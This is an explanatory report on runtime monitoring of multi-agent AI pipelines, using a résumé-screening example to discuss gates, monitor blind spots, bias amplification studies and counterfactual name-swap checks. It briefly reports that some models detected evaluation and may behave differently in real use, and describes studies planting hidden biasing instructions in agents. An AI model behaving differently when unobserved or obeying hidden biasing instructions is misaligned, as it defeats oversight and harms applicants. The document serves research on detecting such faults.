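# Runtime monitoring of AI agent pipelines for bias and factual error

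## What does a monitor in an agent pipeline see?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a résumé and an instruction to score it, the model writes a score. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a role, a task and often tools, such as a search engine or a database. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model decides what to do next, and calls a system a "workflow" if ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. Some of Anthropic's customers call both kinds agents, and that broader sense suits this report better.

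An agent pipeline is a chain or network of language-model calls in which later steps work from the output of earlier ones. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Developers split work up this way because it makes each call's task simpler, although it also makes the system slower. The drawback that matters for monitoring is that a mistake in an early step reaches later steps looking like any other input.

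A monitor is a component that observes a running pipeline and gives a verdict on it. Monitors can check for many faults, from leaked passwords to endless loops. This report covers two: false statements, and decisions that change with a person's sex, ethnicity or other demographic attribute.

### A hiring pipeline

A company might screen job applications with four agents. An extractor reads each résumé and fills in a form with the candidate's jobs, dates, degrees and skills. An assessor scores the form against the job description. A ranker puts the candidates in order, and a writer drafts the recommendation that a recruiter will read. The pipeline has three handoffs, and only the extractor reads the résumé itself.

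Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hiring with LLMs*, built a system much like this, with an extractor, an evaluator, a summarizer and a score formatter. The evaluator looks up the company's own hiring criteria in a document store and awards up to ten points, four of them for work experience. The formatter then reduces the candidate to a row of five numbers. Lo and colleagues see it as an advantage that recruiters can follow each step without going back to the raw résumé. This is convenient, but a recruiter who trusts the form also accepts any errors in it, and the extractor adds to what the résumé says by inferring missing details and recognising skills that the candidate never listed. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) instead has a single model score résumés after reading a few worked examples.

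Suppose a candidate led a team of 4 and the extractor records 14. The assessor gives credit for the experience, the ranker moves the candidate up, and the writer praises the candidate's record of running larger teams. Each of these three later agents did its job correctly on the input it had.

Now suppose that the extractor copies everything faithfully, but the assessor gives 7.1 to a candidate who would have got 7.6 under a different first name. Every sentence in the file may still be true. This could realistically happen. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when scoring Japanese-format résumés, even when explicitly told to disregard name and gender. Lo and colleagues tested how closely their own pipeline's scores agreed with those of human-resources staff, but because the résumés were anonymised, the test could hardly have shown how the agents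 respond to a name.

### What it can observe, and what it can do

A monitor works from the trace, a step-by-step record of one run. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a format in which each entry records the acting agent and its role, the action it took, the result, and links from claims to their supporting evidence. An action may be a message, a call to an outside tool, a read or write in shared memory, a delegation to another agent, or the end of the run. In the hiring pipeline, the trace would contain the résumé, the extractor's form, the assessor's score with any reasons it wrote down, the ranking and the draft recommendation. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported results from their method, but their list is a reasonable summary of what a well-instrumented pipeline exposes.

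A monitor sees a model's outputs and perhaps a few internal signals such as probabilities, but not its full reasoning state (Ferrando 2025, *Watchdogs and Oracles*). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text, but it may not be a complete account of the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched hiring, loan and university-admission decisions for factors that changed the outcome but were rarely mentioned in the written reasoning, and found such factors in the hiring task. The same search also found gender effects that a model did mention. Reading the stated reasoning can therefore reveal bias, but finding none there is only weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

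Depending on how engineers have connected it to the pipeline, a monitor can log a fault for later study or flag it for a person's attention. A monitor with more authority can block or correct the output. A monitor is a gate if it sits at a handoff and can stop or correct the output before the next agent receives it. Anthropic's guide also uses "gate" for a programmatic check between two steps of a chain. The mediator that Paduraru and colleagues describe can similarly allow, rewrite or block actions that reach the outside world.

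A monitor that sees an event cannot always stop it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes connections that only report activity from connections that hold an operation back while the monitors decide. If the hiring software tells the monitor about the extractor's form after passing the form on, the monitor can still raise an alarm, but the assessor has already read the 14. A connection of the second kind, a gate, prevents harm only if everything that could do damage passes through it, it rejects every unsafe case, and the software carries out the rejection.

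### From event to verdict

Computer scientists have checked running systems against written requirements for decades, under the name of runtime verification, in aircraft and distributed networks among other places. The basic loop is short. In the hiring pipeline it might go like this:

1. Observe an event. The extractor finishes a form, and the surrounding software sends the monitor a copy along with the candidate's number and the résumé.
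2. Project the event into the monitor's terms. To check team sizes, the monitor keeps the candidate's number, the figure on the form and the matching line of the résumé. It drops everything else.
3. Evaluate a property, that is, a requirement precise enough for a program to test. Here the two figures must be equal, and 14 is not 4.
4. Return a verdict. The monitor rejects the form.

A verdict is the monitor's judgement on what it has observed, and it can be more than a yes or no. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, translates every monitor's output into a common set of verdicts (permit, reject, inconclusive and error). A separate policy then picks the response, which is useful because the same verdict may call for different responses in different places. The policy also has to cover cases where no usable verdict arrives in time. A fail-open system lets the output through, while a fail-closed one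 holds it.

The second step looks like housekeeping, yet it settles what the monitor can ever find out. Ferrando states the requirement exactly. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of the pipeline, obs(τ) what the monitor retains of a history, and b(τ) the correct answer to the monitor's question. The projection is sufficient if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two histories look the same to a monitor but call for different answers, the monitor cannot get both right, however capable it is. For example, if a company removes names and gender from the monitor's view of its hiring pipeline to protect applicants' privacy, the monitor can still check team sizes but can no longer detect whether scores differ between men and women.

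Ferrando tested this on a simulated agent that repairs computer incidents and then publishes a report. One monitor tracked the order of events, such as whether approval came before the repair, but never received the report's text. Another received the report's text and destination but no information about approvals. Scripted runs contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones. In a further test, Ferrando removed the incident number from the input of the monitor that tracked approvals, and it then accepted an approval for one incident as approval for another. A hiring monitor could fail in the same way by confirming that a degree is genuine and approving a candidate who doesn't hold it. These small, constructed cases demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it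 causes failures in practice.

The loop itself adds little delay. In Ferrando's timings, attaching one monitor to a tool call added about 0.28 milliseconds. But those monitors returned results immediately, and one that calls its own language model will take far longer.

### Why an audit before release is not enough

An audit examines a system before it goes into use, on cases that the auditors choose. They can take their time and try situations that may be rare in practice, but they cannot test the applications that will arrive next month. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives further reasons to keep measuring after release. Test environments are controlled, unlike real use. AI systems may also give different answers to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated,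 which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agent systems and argue that failures often arise from the way the parts work together. For example, a ranker that sorts perfectly in its own tests can still produce a wrong ranking if it receives a false number. By their count, 105 of the papers deal mainly with evaluating behaviour and only 14 with whether the evidence for a system stays valid over time.

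Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) observe in *Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers, too, have traditionally evaluated systems once, on a fixed dataset, though the applicants and the system's surroundings may change, sometimes because of the system's own past decisions. They instead re-estimate fairness with each new decision. Their monitor only observes the system and returns a range that should contain the true fairness value with a chosen level of confidence. An enforcer, in their terms, may also overwrite decisions to keep that value within bounds.

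A clean report from a monitor is weaker evidence of a sound model than it may seem. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model treats all similar inputs similarly, every sequence of its decisions will too. But a sequence without violations doesn't show that the model is sound, because the inputs that would expose it may not have turned up. If the monitor raises no alarm in six months of hiring, the company learns only how the model behaved during that period. The paper therefore presents monitoring as a complement to testing before release. In its experiments, models built for robustness committed fewer violations in use, though still a considerable number.

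### One run or several

The two faults in the hiring example differ in a way that largely determines how a monitor can catch them. To find the false 14, a monitor needs one run and something to compare the number with, in this case the résumé. The résumé serves as an oracle, the general term for anything that supplies the right answer or a relation that right answers must satisfy. Without it, the monitor can't detect the error, because 14 is an ordinary size for a team.

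A monitor with the complete trace of the candidate who scored 7.1 would find an accurate form, sensible stated reasons and a defensible score. Nothing in the trace shows that the candidate would have scored 7.6 with a different first name. Bias here means a systematic difference in treatment caused by an attribute, so detecting it usually requires comparing at least two cases. A monitor can sometimes catch it in a single run, for example when an assessor writes that a woman of this age will probably want children soon and marks her down for it.

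In formal verification, comparative requirements are called hyperproperties. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) defines them as requirements that relate several runs of a system, so a single run may not be enough to check them. They are more demanding to monitor. A monitor for a single-run property can typically discard a run after evaluating it, but a monitor for hyperproperties has to keep the runs it has seen and repeatedly check the growing collection, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains.

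Asking a capable model to imagine the second run, and to judge whether this candidate would have scored the same as a man, is probably not an adequate substitute for executing it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this approach on a related problem, in which monitors had to judge whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. Monitors that imagined the second run were right 50.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When Xu executed a second run and supplied the same rule for comparing the two, accuracy rose to 90.0%. These figures will not carry over to hiring scores, but the monitor lacks the same sort of information in both cases.

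One way to get a second case for comparison is to wait for it. Gupta and colleagues' tool, Clemont, stores past decisions and raises an alarm when two inputs are within a set distance of each other but their outputs differ by more than a set limit. It also returns the earlier cases that conflict with the new one so that a person can review them. For the hiring pipeline, someone would have to define how similar two résumés must be, and the monitor would raise no alarm until a sufficiently similar candidate applied.

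Another answer is to compare groups. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a working monitor that tracks the rate of an outcome in each group and issues a warning when the rates drift too far apart. With A = 1 for a candidate who makes the shortlist, and G for membership of a group, one such requirement reads

|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest gap that the operator will tolerate. A monitor of this type can forget individual decisions and keep only running counts, which makes it much lighter than Clemont. It does need many decisions before the rates mean anything, and it has to deal in statistics, which *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) places beyond the automata-based monitors familiar from runtime verification. Nor does a gap in rates establish its cause, since the two groups may differ in experience or in the posts they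 apply for. To isolate the attribute, a monitor can create the missing case itself, by changing the candidate's demographic details and running the pipeline again.

A monitor can report that a score varied with an attribute, and by how much, but even when the difference is real, people have to judge whether it is unjust. Baumeister and colleagues ran FairMon on a month of content-moderation decisions from the Google Play Store. Throughout December 2025, software alone handled over 90% of the Italian and English cases, while the share for German fluctuated and often fell below 80%. This is a difference in treatment by language, but whether it wronged anyone depends on things FairMon didn't measure, such as whether the human moderators judged better than the software. According to a summary by the law firm Michalsons, a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC makes a similar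 distinction between the bias a system needs to work and unwanted bias, which is the problem. A hiring pipeline, for example, is supposed to treat a qualified nurse differently from an unqualified one.

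## Does bias grow as it passes from agent to agent?

In the hiring pipeline, the assessor gave 7.1 to a candidate who would have got 7.6 under a different first name. The ranker and the writer then work from that score, and they may widen the half-point gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Amplification means growth in the size of a bias or error from one stage to a later one. If pipelines reliably amplified bias, a company that had found only a small bias in each of its agents could still have a large bias in its decisions.

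Bias often persists as it passes from agent to agent, but whether it grows depends on the model, on how the agents are connected and, more than it should, on how the researchers measured it. Several papers report that bias grows, but their results support only this weaker conclusion.

### How bias gets from one agent to the next

The simplest way for bias to pass between agents is through a slanted summary. Suppose the extractor writes that a man "led" a project, but that a woman with the same line on her résumé "supported" it. The assessor receives these summaries but not the résumés, so it scores two different records, and each score may be reasonable for the record it was given.

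Slanted background material can do the same. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, asked a chain of four agents which of three visa applicants with the same qualifications, aged 40, 60 and 90, to prioritise. A Gemini model first gave them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Li and colleagues then added a sentence stating that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent now gave the 40-year-old 0.6, and the other three gave 0.7. Most of the shift came from the added sentence, and the chain contributed the last 0.1.

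Bias can also grow when an agent passes on its reasons, which give the next agent something to agree with. In another of these runs, the first agent gave 0.5 to a 100-year-old woman because of her age and Hispanic background. The second repeated the reason almost word for word and gave 0.6, and the third and fourth gave 0.7, though none of them had learned anything new about her. With two DeepSeek models, bias grew less when each agent saw only the previous agent's opinion instead of the whole history, which suggests that repetition was part of the cause.

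Bias can also pass from one agent to the next without being stated. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had teams of five agents assess emergency patients, changing only the stated race between versions of each case. The teams gave the Black version slightly more urgent care. Removing every mention of race from what the final step read changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels on a five-level urgency scale, sometimes widening it and sometimes narrowing it. The earlier agents had already built the difference into their urgency ratings and test orders. In a rerun that included written reasons, none of the 1,983 rationales for the differing decisions mentioned race. Hiding the candidate's name from the ranker would likewise not change the 7.1.

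Memory can carry bias into later conversations. Some agents store past conversations and look up relevant parts, so a recruiter's complaint about one older employee may reappear as context when the agent assesses an unrelated applicant.

A shared prompt can bias several agents without any of them passing the bias on. If a company tells every agent to look for "cultural fit", each one applies the phrase itself, so the bias enters at several stages. The same happens when all the agents share a bias because they run on the same model. Agreement among such agents is poor evidence that they are right.

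### Growing certainty in a chain

Li and colleagues make the most direct claim that pipelines amplify bias. Their benchmark has 70 scenarios, including organ transplants, visas and job offers. Each scenario presents three candidates who differ in age, gender and race, and an agent divides a probability of 1 among them. In the basic set-up, four identical agents run in a chain, and each reads the original question and the reasoning of every agent before it.

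The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally an agent spreads its probability:

G(p) = Σ (2l − k − 1) p₍l₎ / (k − 1).

The sum runs over l from 1 to k, where k is the number of candidates and p₍1₎ to p₍k₎ are their probabilities in ascending order. With three candidates the formula reduces to the largest probability minus the smallest. An even split gives 0, and complete certainty gives 1.

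Suppose one agent gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the next gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The paper's worked example uses the same probabilities but gives coefficients of 0.267 and 0.400, because its appendix uses a version of the formula whose values are a third smaller. The slip doesn't affect the main results, because Li and colleagues report a relative Gini, which divides each agent's average coefficient by the first agent's, and the ratio here is 1.5 with either formula.

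In the basic chain, the coefficient rose between the first and last agents for seven of eight models, by 22% for Step-1 and by 65% for GPT-4o-mini. It fell by 20% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.149 to 0.119, although the paper describes the growth as consistent. Giving the agents different professions didn't prevent the rise in the other seven models. Giving them different tasks helped only temporarily. With DeepSeek-V3, an agent assigned to reflect critically on the earlier answers lowered the coefficient from 0.147 to 0.091, below its value at the start of the chain, but the summarizer after it raised it back to 0.148.

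Li and colleagues also tried three more elaborate networks, in which several agents work side by side and a summarizer combines their views. In all three, the final summarizer's output was more certain than the first agent's for every model. When the researchers connected four densely linked groups end to end, the coefficient rose to 1.6 to 2.6 times its starting value, depending on the model. Mixing two models produced growth between what each produced alone.

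These results are good evidence that probability becomes more unevenly spread from agent to agent, but that isn't necessarily bias. The coefficient measures how uneven the spread is, not who benefits or why. Li and colleagues treat an even split as the impartial answer, yet some of their scenarios give reasons to depart from it. In the transplant case, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents cite life expectancy. In one hiring case, GPT-4o's preferred candidate is the only one whose description mentions launching a diversity initiative, and the agents cite that initiative. The prompts also explicitly told the agents to consider age, race and gender.

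A fall in the coefficient can be just as misleading. In a scenario about dating, the last agent in one chain returned almost equal probabilities, which would count as a reduction in bias, but the reason it gave was about an insurance claim that was not in the question.

Li and colleagues found that the last agent in a DeepSeek-V3 chain tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. This is better evidence of a demographic preference, but they counted only the final choices, so it can't show that the preference grew along the chain. The safest reading is that agents become more certain as they read one another's reasons. That would strengthen a well-founded preference as much as a prejudice, and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the Gini coefficient rose would flag both.

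### A planted preference

One way around this problem is to plant a bias whose direction is known. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models that predicted which students would fail a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. A hidden instruction told selected agents to lean towards one sex in borderline cases.

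The study compared three pipelines. In the first, a single agent makes the prediction. The second adds an agent that summarises patterns in the data for the predictor. The third also has a conventional machine-learning classifier and a judge agent, which decides whenever the classifier and the predictor disagree.

Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, is

FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_n − b_n),

where b is the predicted failure rate without the hidden instruction, r is the rate with it, f is the favoured group and n is the other group. Suppose the pipeline normally predicts that 30% of women and 30% of men will fail. With an instruction to favour women, the figures become 25% and 37%. The favoured group has gained 0.05 and the other has lost 0.07, so FBS is 0.12. Because the formula subtracts the pipeline's ordinary behaviour, a gap that already existed doesn't count. This makes it a cleaner measure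 than the Gini coefficient, although it tracks obedience to a planted instruction, and a model's own leanings may travel differently.

Wu and colleagues conclude that exposing all the agents together can produce more bias than the total from exposing them one at a time. Their main example is Gemini 3 in the three-agent pipeline, on the mathematics data with the instruction to favour women. Exposing each agent separately gives biases of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Exposing all three at once gives 0.366, almost double.

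The results for the other models don't support this. The table shows the same calculation for all five models, and the result for a single agent given the same instruction.

| Model | Lone agent | Three agents, sum of separate exposures | Three agents, all exposed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
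| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen all fall below the sum. GPT-5.4 exceeds it by 0.033, but each figure in that comparison has a standard error of 0.023 to 0.028, so the excess could easily be noise. The mathematics test set was only a fifth of the records, or about 79 students. Gemini's excess is too large to dismiss as noise, but on the Portuguese data it shrinks to 0.027 (0.140 against a sum of 0.113). Wu and colleagues describe the effect in the two-agent pipeline as smaller than the sum.

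The comparison with lone agents is arguably more important. For four of the five models, a biased agent working alone shifted the predictions more than a pipeline of three biased agents did. The classifier probably explains much of this, because it never receives the hidden instruction and its prediction stands whenever the predictor agrees with it. When only the predictor was biased, adding the classifier and the judge cut FBS by 74% on average, compared with the two-agent pipeline. The protection weakened when the judge was also biased, since the judge settles disagreements.

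The effect also depended on the direction of the planted bias. For lone agents on the mathematics data, the instruction to favour women had an average effect of 0.246, compared with 0.095 for the instruction to favour men. On the Portuguese data, the instruction to favour men had the larger effect. An auditor who planted a bias in only one direction could therefore badly misjudge how easily a pipeline is swayed.

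### Teams that discuss

In some pipelines, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied such discussions in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, using three stereotype benchmarks. A typical question asks which of two people, one old and one young, struggled with some software, but doesn't give enough information to tell. The correct answer is "unknown", and choosing either person counts as a stereotyped answer. Most teams had four agents and up to four rounds of discussion.

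Nguyen and colleagues split the growth of bias into three rates, each calculated for a given round:

- Emergence is the share of all conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time in that round.
- Propagation is the number of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer somebody has already given, divided by the number that could have switched to one.
- Amplification is the number of agents giving a stereotyped answer in that round, divided by the number that gave one before the discussion began.

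Emergence reached 70%, propagation exceeded 80% and amplification exceeded 3. Emergence and propagation peaked in the first round of discussion and then dropped quickly, so a monitor that checked only the final answer would have missed most of the spread as it happened.

But these extremes come from teams in which Nguyen and colleagues told the agents to represent social groups with a stake in the question. The threefold amplification came from a small Qwen model whose agents were also told to compete. With GPT-4.1-mini, rival groups and competition cut the share of conversations that ended free of stereotypes from 86.4% to 26.7% on one benchmark. A team with no group identities and instructions to cooperate scored 93.1%, the same as a single agent. On the other two benchmarks, the share went from 88.1% for a single agent to 88.7% for the team, and from 76.2% to 74.8%. Smaller models, however,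 got worse even when they cooperated. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 66.0% to 59.6% on the first benchmark.

A team counts as free of stereotypes only if all its agents are. Four agents have four chances to produce a stereotype, so some decline in the share of stereotype-free teams would be likely even if the agents never spoke to each other. The amplification rate can also mislead, because it can be highest where there is least bias. A team that goes from one biased agent to two scores 2, while a team with three biased agents throughout scores 1. In the GPT teams, cooperation produced more amplification than competition, yet far more of the cooperative conversations ended without a stereotype.

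In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams, each made up of three different models with no rival identities. Each team discussed real records until its members agreed or five rounds had passed. Twelve teams predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight judged whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. Bias here meant a gap between men and women in how well the predictions performed, for instance in accuracy.

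The typical team was slightly less biased than its members. The median change in the accuracy gap was -3% on the income data and -8% on the credit data. The median change was negative on both datasets for five of the six measures. The exception was the gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. But a few teams were much more biased than their members. At the 99th percentile, the accuracy gap more than doubled on both datasets, and the precision gap on the income data grew roughly tenfold.

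Those extremes should be read with some caution. With 20 teams, the 99th percentile depends on one or two comparisons, and a percentage increase can look very large when the starting value is small. Grok 4 had a precision gap of 0.023 on the income data, so a team with a gap of 0.23 would count as ten times as biased as Grok.

The results for individual teams are more reliable evidence of this. In one team, the members had accuracy gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115, and the team's gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the format of the discussion. In another, the members' gaps were 0.095, 0.108 and 0.109, and the team's was lower, at 0.092 or 0.077. The members' gaps are so similar across the two teams that nobody could have used them to predict which team would improve. A bank that has tested each model separately therefore still has to test the team.

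### Bias kept in memory

*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the growth of bias over time within a single agent. The researchers connected six models to three memory systems and simulated 100 exchanges with a user. In a set share of the exchanges, up to 30%, the user's question included a prejudiced remark, such as a story blaming a bad experience on somebody's background. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the agent on a benchmark of 3,776 decisions, without letting it store the test in its memory.

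The agent scored people from 0 to 100, and the measure of bias was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. After 80 exchanges with the highest rate of prejudiced remarks, this standard deviation had risen for DeepSeek-V3.1 by 5.65 points with one memory system, 2.31 with another and 1.72 with the third. If there were only two groups, a rise of 5.65 would mean that their averages had moved about 11 points further apart. For Claude Haiku 3, the rises with the same three systems were 0.72, 2.43 and 0.23.

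The curves for GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.2-3B stayed fairly flat even when prejudiced remarks were frequent. Llama-3.2-3B is by far the smallest of the open models, and Ma and colleagues suggest that it picks up less from its context. If so, the ability to pick things up from context makes memory useful to a large model but also makes the model easier to prejudice.

They also fed in one kind of prejudice at a time and tested for the others. In 70.19% of these combinations, bias in the unrelated area went up. This is weaker evidence that one bias spreads to others than it appears, because the count includes increases of any size, and random variation alone would produce increases about half the time. Remarks about age often reduced other biases, perhaps because they directed the model's attention to speed and efficiency.

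Ma and colleagues had a separate agent inspect the memories the first agent retrieved and attach a warning to any that looked prejudiced. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, bias grew 43% to 55% less. With Llama-3.2-3B, the results ranged from a 31% reduction to an 11% increase, so this kind of monitor needs a model that can recognise prejudice.

### Why the studies disagree

The cleanest way to test for growth is to change only the demographic label on a case and measure the gap before and after the agents interact. Wang and colleagues did this with 120 real emergency cases, five models and four ways of connecting a team. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the Black version of a patient received more urgent care on average than the White version, before and after the discussion. The gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. Averaged over all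 20, it was 0.044 urgency levels at both stages, equivalent to moving one patient in 23 up by a level.

The discussions therefore preserved the bias but did not add to it on average. No way of connecting the agents was safe for every model. A chain, for example, increased the gap for Qwen3 from 0.033 to 0.064 but reduced it for Mistral from 0.086 to 0.053. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) likewise saw no steady growth in bias as they prompted models to deliberate more, though each condition was a single model call, not a pipeline.

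Part of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. Li and colleagues measured certainty, Wu and colleagues measured obedience to a hidden instruction, Nguyen and colleagues measured stereotyped answers, and Madigan and colleagues measured gaps in performance. Any of these can rise without any change in how a pipeline treats two otherwise identical people.

Bias tends to grow most in experiments whose instructions invite it, by telling agents to weigh race and gender, defend a social group or favour one sex. These experiments show what could happen in a badly designed or compromised pipeline. A company whose prompts contain no such instructions should probably expect results closer to those of Wang and colleagues or the cooperative GPT-4.1-mini teams.

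Discussion pulls agents towards the majority, which is also a reason to expect bias to persist more often than it grows. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, three of the five agents initially rated the Black version one level more urgent than the White version, and after one round all five did, so the average gap rose from 0.6 levels to 1. If only two had started out that way, the same pressure would probably have reduced the gap from 0.4 to 0. Over many cases, such increases and decreases can cancel out. Discussion tends to remove errors that differ from agent to agent, but not a leaning that most of them share.

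Finally, a score gap can have larger consequences without getting any bigger. If the company shortlists everyone with at least 7.5, a candidate scored 7.1 is rejected, while the same candidate scored 7.6 makes the shortlist, even though the ranker added no bias. For a candidate at 9, the same half-point would change nothing. The average score gap and the number of changed decisions can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same pipeline.

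To find out whether its pipeline amplifies bias, a company would have to run matched versions of the same cases through the whole pipeline and record the gap between their results in the same units at every handoff. It would also need a single agent's results on those cases for comparison, as in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), which runs one agent and a team of nine on identical simulated disasters. Checking only the final decision can miss bias that appears earlier. When Wang and colleagues varied sex instead of race, teams connected through a central agent developed a gap in favour of men in medical imaging orders during the first round of discussion, but the gap had disappeared by the time the teams committed to a decision.

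## How does a counterfactual check test an agent for bias?

A counterfactual check compares how an agent treats the same case under two identities. The monitor takes a job application, changes the details that reveal the candidate's sex or ethnicity, and runs the agent on both versions, which are called a counterfactual pair. If the two versions describe identical careers and the agent consistently scores one higher, the changed details must be the reason.

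### Building a pair

In the hiring pipeline, a check for sex bias would have five steps:

1. Choose the attribute and the groups to compare, here men and women.
2. Write the altered version. "Emma" becomes "Daniel", and the pronouns, the email address and anything else that identifies the candidate as a woman change to match.
3. Confirm that nothing else changed. Both versions must contain the same jobs, dates, degrees and skills.
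4. Run both versions with the same instructions and settings. Each needs its own call, so that the agent never has the two side by side.
5. Compare the decisions and the scores.

An audit can cover several groups at once with a matched set. Morla and colleagues combine three racial groups with two sexes, which gives six versions of each case. This can reveal a bias against Black women, for example, that separate averages for race and sex would hide.

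Steps 2 and 3 are harder than they look. Auditors often use a language model to write the versions, and it may accidentally make one candidate sound more qualified. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a method from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that reduces this risk. One stage writes a résumé with no demographic signals, and a later stage adds a single signal, with instructions not to change the qualifications. They also include candidates who don't suit the job, because a bias can promote an unqualified person as well as demote a qualified one. If a language model does the scoring, they recommend using a different family of models to write the résumés, in case a model scores its own style higher.

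A monitor in a live pipeline works from a real application rather than a neutral résumé, so it has to find every signal of the trait being tested. If it changes Emma's name to a man's but misses a line about captaining the women's rowing team, the altered application contains conflicting signals, and the company can learn little from the comparison.

### Where the method comes from

Economists tested employers this way long before anyone tested language models. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ in some sign of a protected characteristic. In the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés that they had randomly assigned White-sounding or African-American-sounding names. Because the names were random,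 differences in qualifications couldn't explain a systematic difference in the replies. It took about 10 résumés with White-sounding names to get one callback, and about 15 with African-American-sounding names, according to NBER's summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*.

An auditor can submit the same résumé to a language model under two names, because the model keeps no memory of earlier calls unless a developer supplies one. An employer who received both copies would probably notice. Using the same résumé removes other differences between candidates from the comparison, which makes small effects easier to detect.

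The check is also a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the right output. They test a relation between outputs instead. For example, nobody may know how many results a search should return, but adding a filter should never return more. Likewise, nobody knows whether Emma deserves 7.1 or 7.6, but the score shouldn't depend on the name. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, write this requirement as

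f(x) = f(O(x)),

where f(x) is the model's decision on case x, and O is a change to features that should be irrelevant. This relation serves as the oracle. It can't establish that a decision is good, however: an agent that gave every candidate 7.1 would pass.

### What a name swap leaves out

The word "counterfactual" comes from a more ambitious idea in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Describing that world requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on others. Kusner and colleagues first use the model to infer facts about the person that nobody observed, then change the person's group, and finally recalculate the facts that the group would have influenced.

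Suppose women in Emma's industry get fewer chances to lead projects. A causal model might infer Emma's ability from her record, then work out what record an equally able man would have built, which could include a leadership post that Emma never held. A name swap would give Daniel exactly Emma's record, so it can catch an agent that reacts to the name, but not one that marks Emma down for lacking opportunities that men received.

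A counterfactual check that changes only protected attributes can miss a large part of the disparity between groups. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a simple classifier on US census data as a stand-in for hiring software. It advanced women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Barach then neutralised the sex, race and age inputs and corrected every decision that changed as a result, which raised the figure to 44.9%. A large gap remained because education, working hours and other supposedly neutral features also differed between the groups.

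The causal version is hard to apply in practice because, as Anthis and Veitch (2023) note, nobody can directly observe counterfactuals in real-world data. A company would have to defend its assumptions about how sex shapes a career, and others could reasonably dispute them. A name swap needs only access to the agent. Morla and colleagues accordingly don't claim the stronger guarantee for their swaps, and they point out that a name also signals social class and familiarity. For a running monitor, the swap is probably the better choice, as long as nobody takes a clean result as proof of equal treatment in the wider sense.

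### Flip rate and score difference

The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs whose two versions receive different decisions. For n candidates and two groups g and h, let Aᵢ(g) be the decision on candidate i in the version for group g, with 1 for the shortlist and 0 for rejection. Then

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[Aᵢ(g) ≠ Aᵢ(h)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. If Xᵢ(g) is the corresponding score, the mean absolute score difference is

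score difference = (1/n) Σ |Xᵢ(g) − Xᵢ(h)|.

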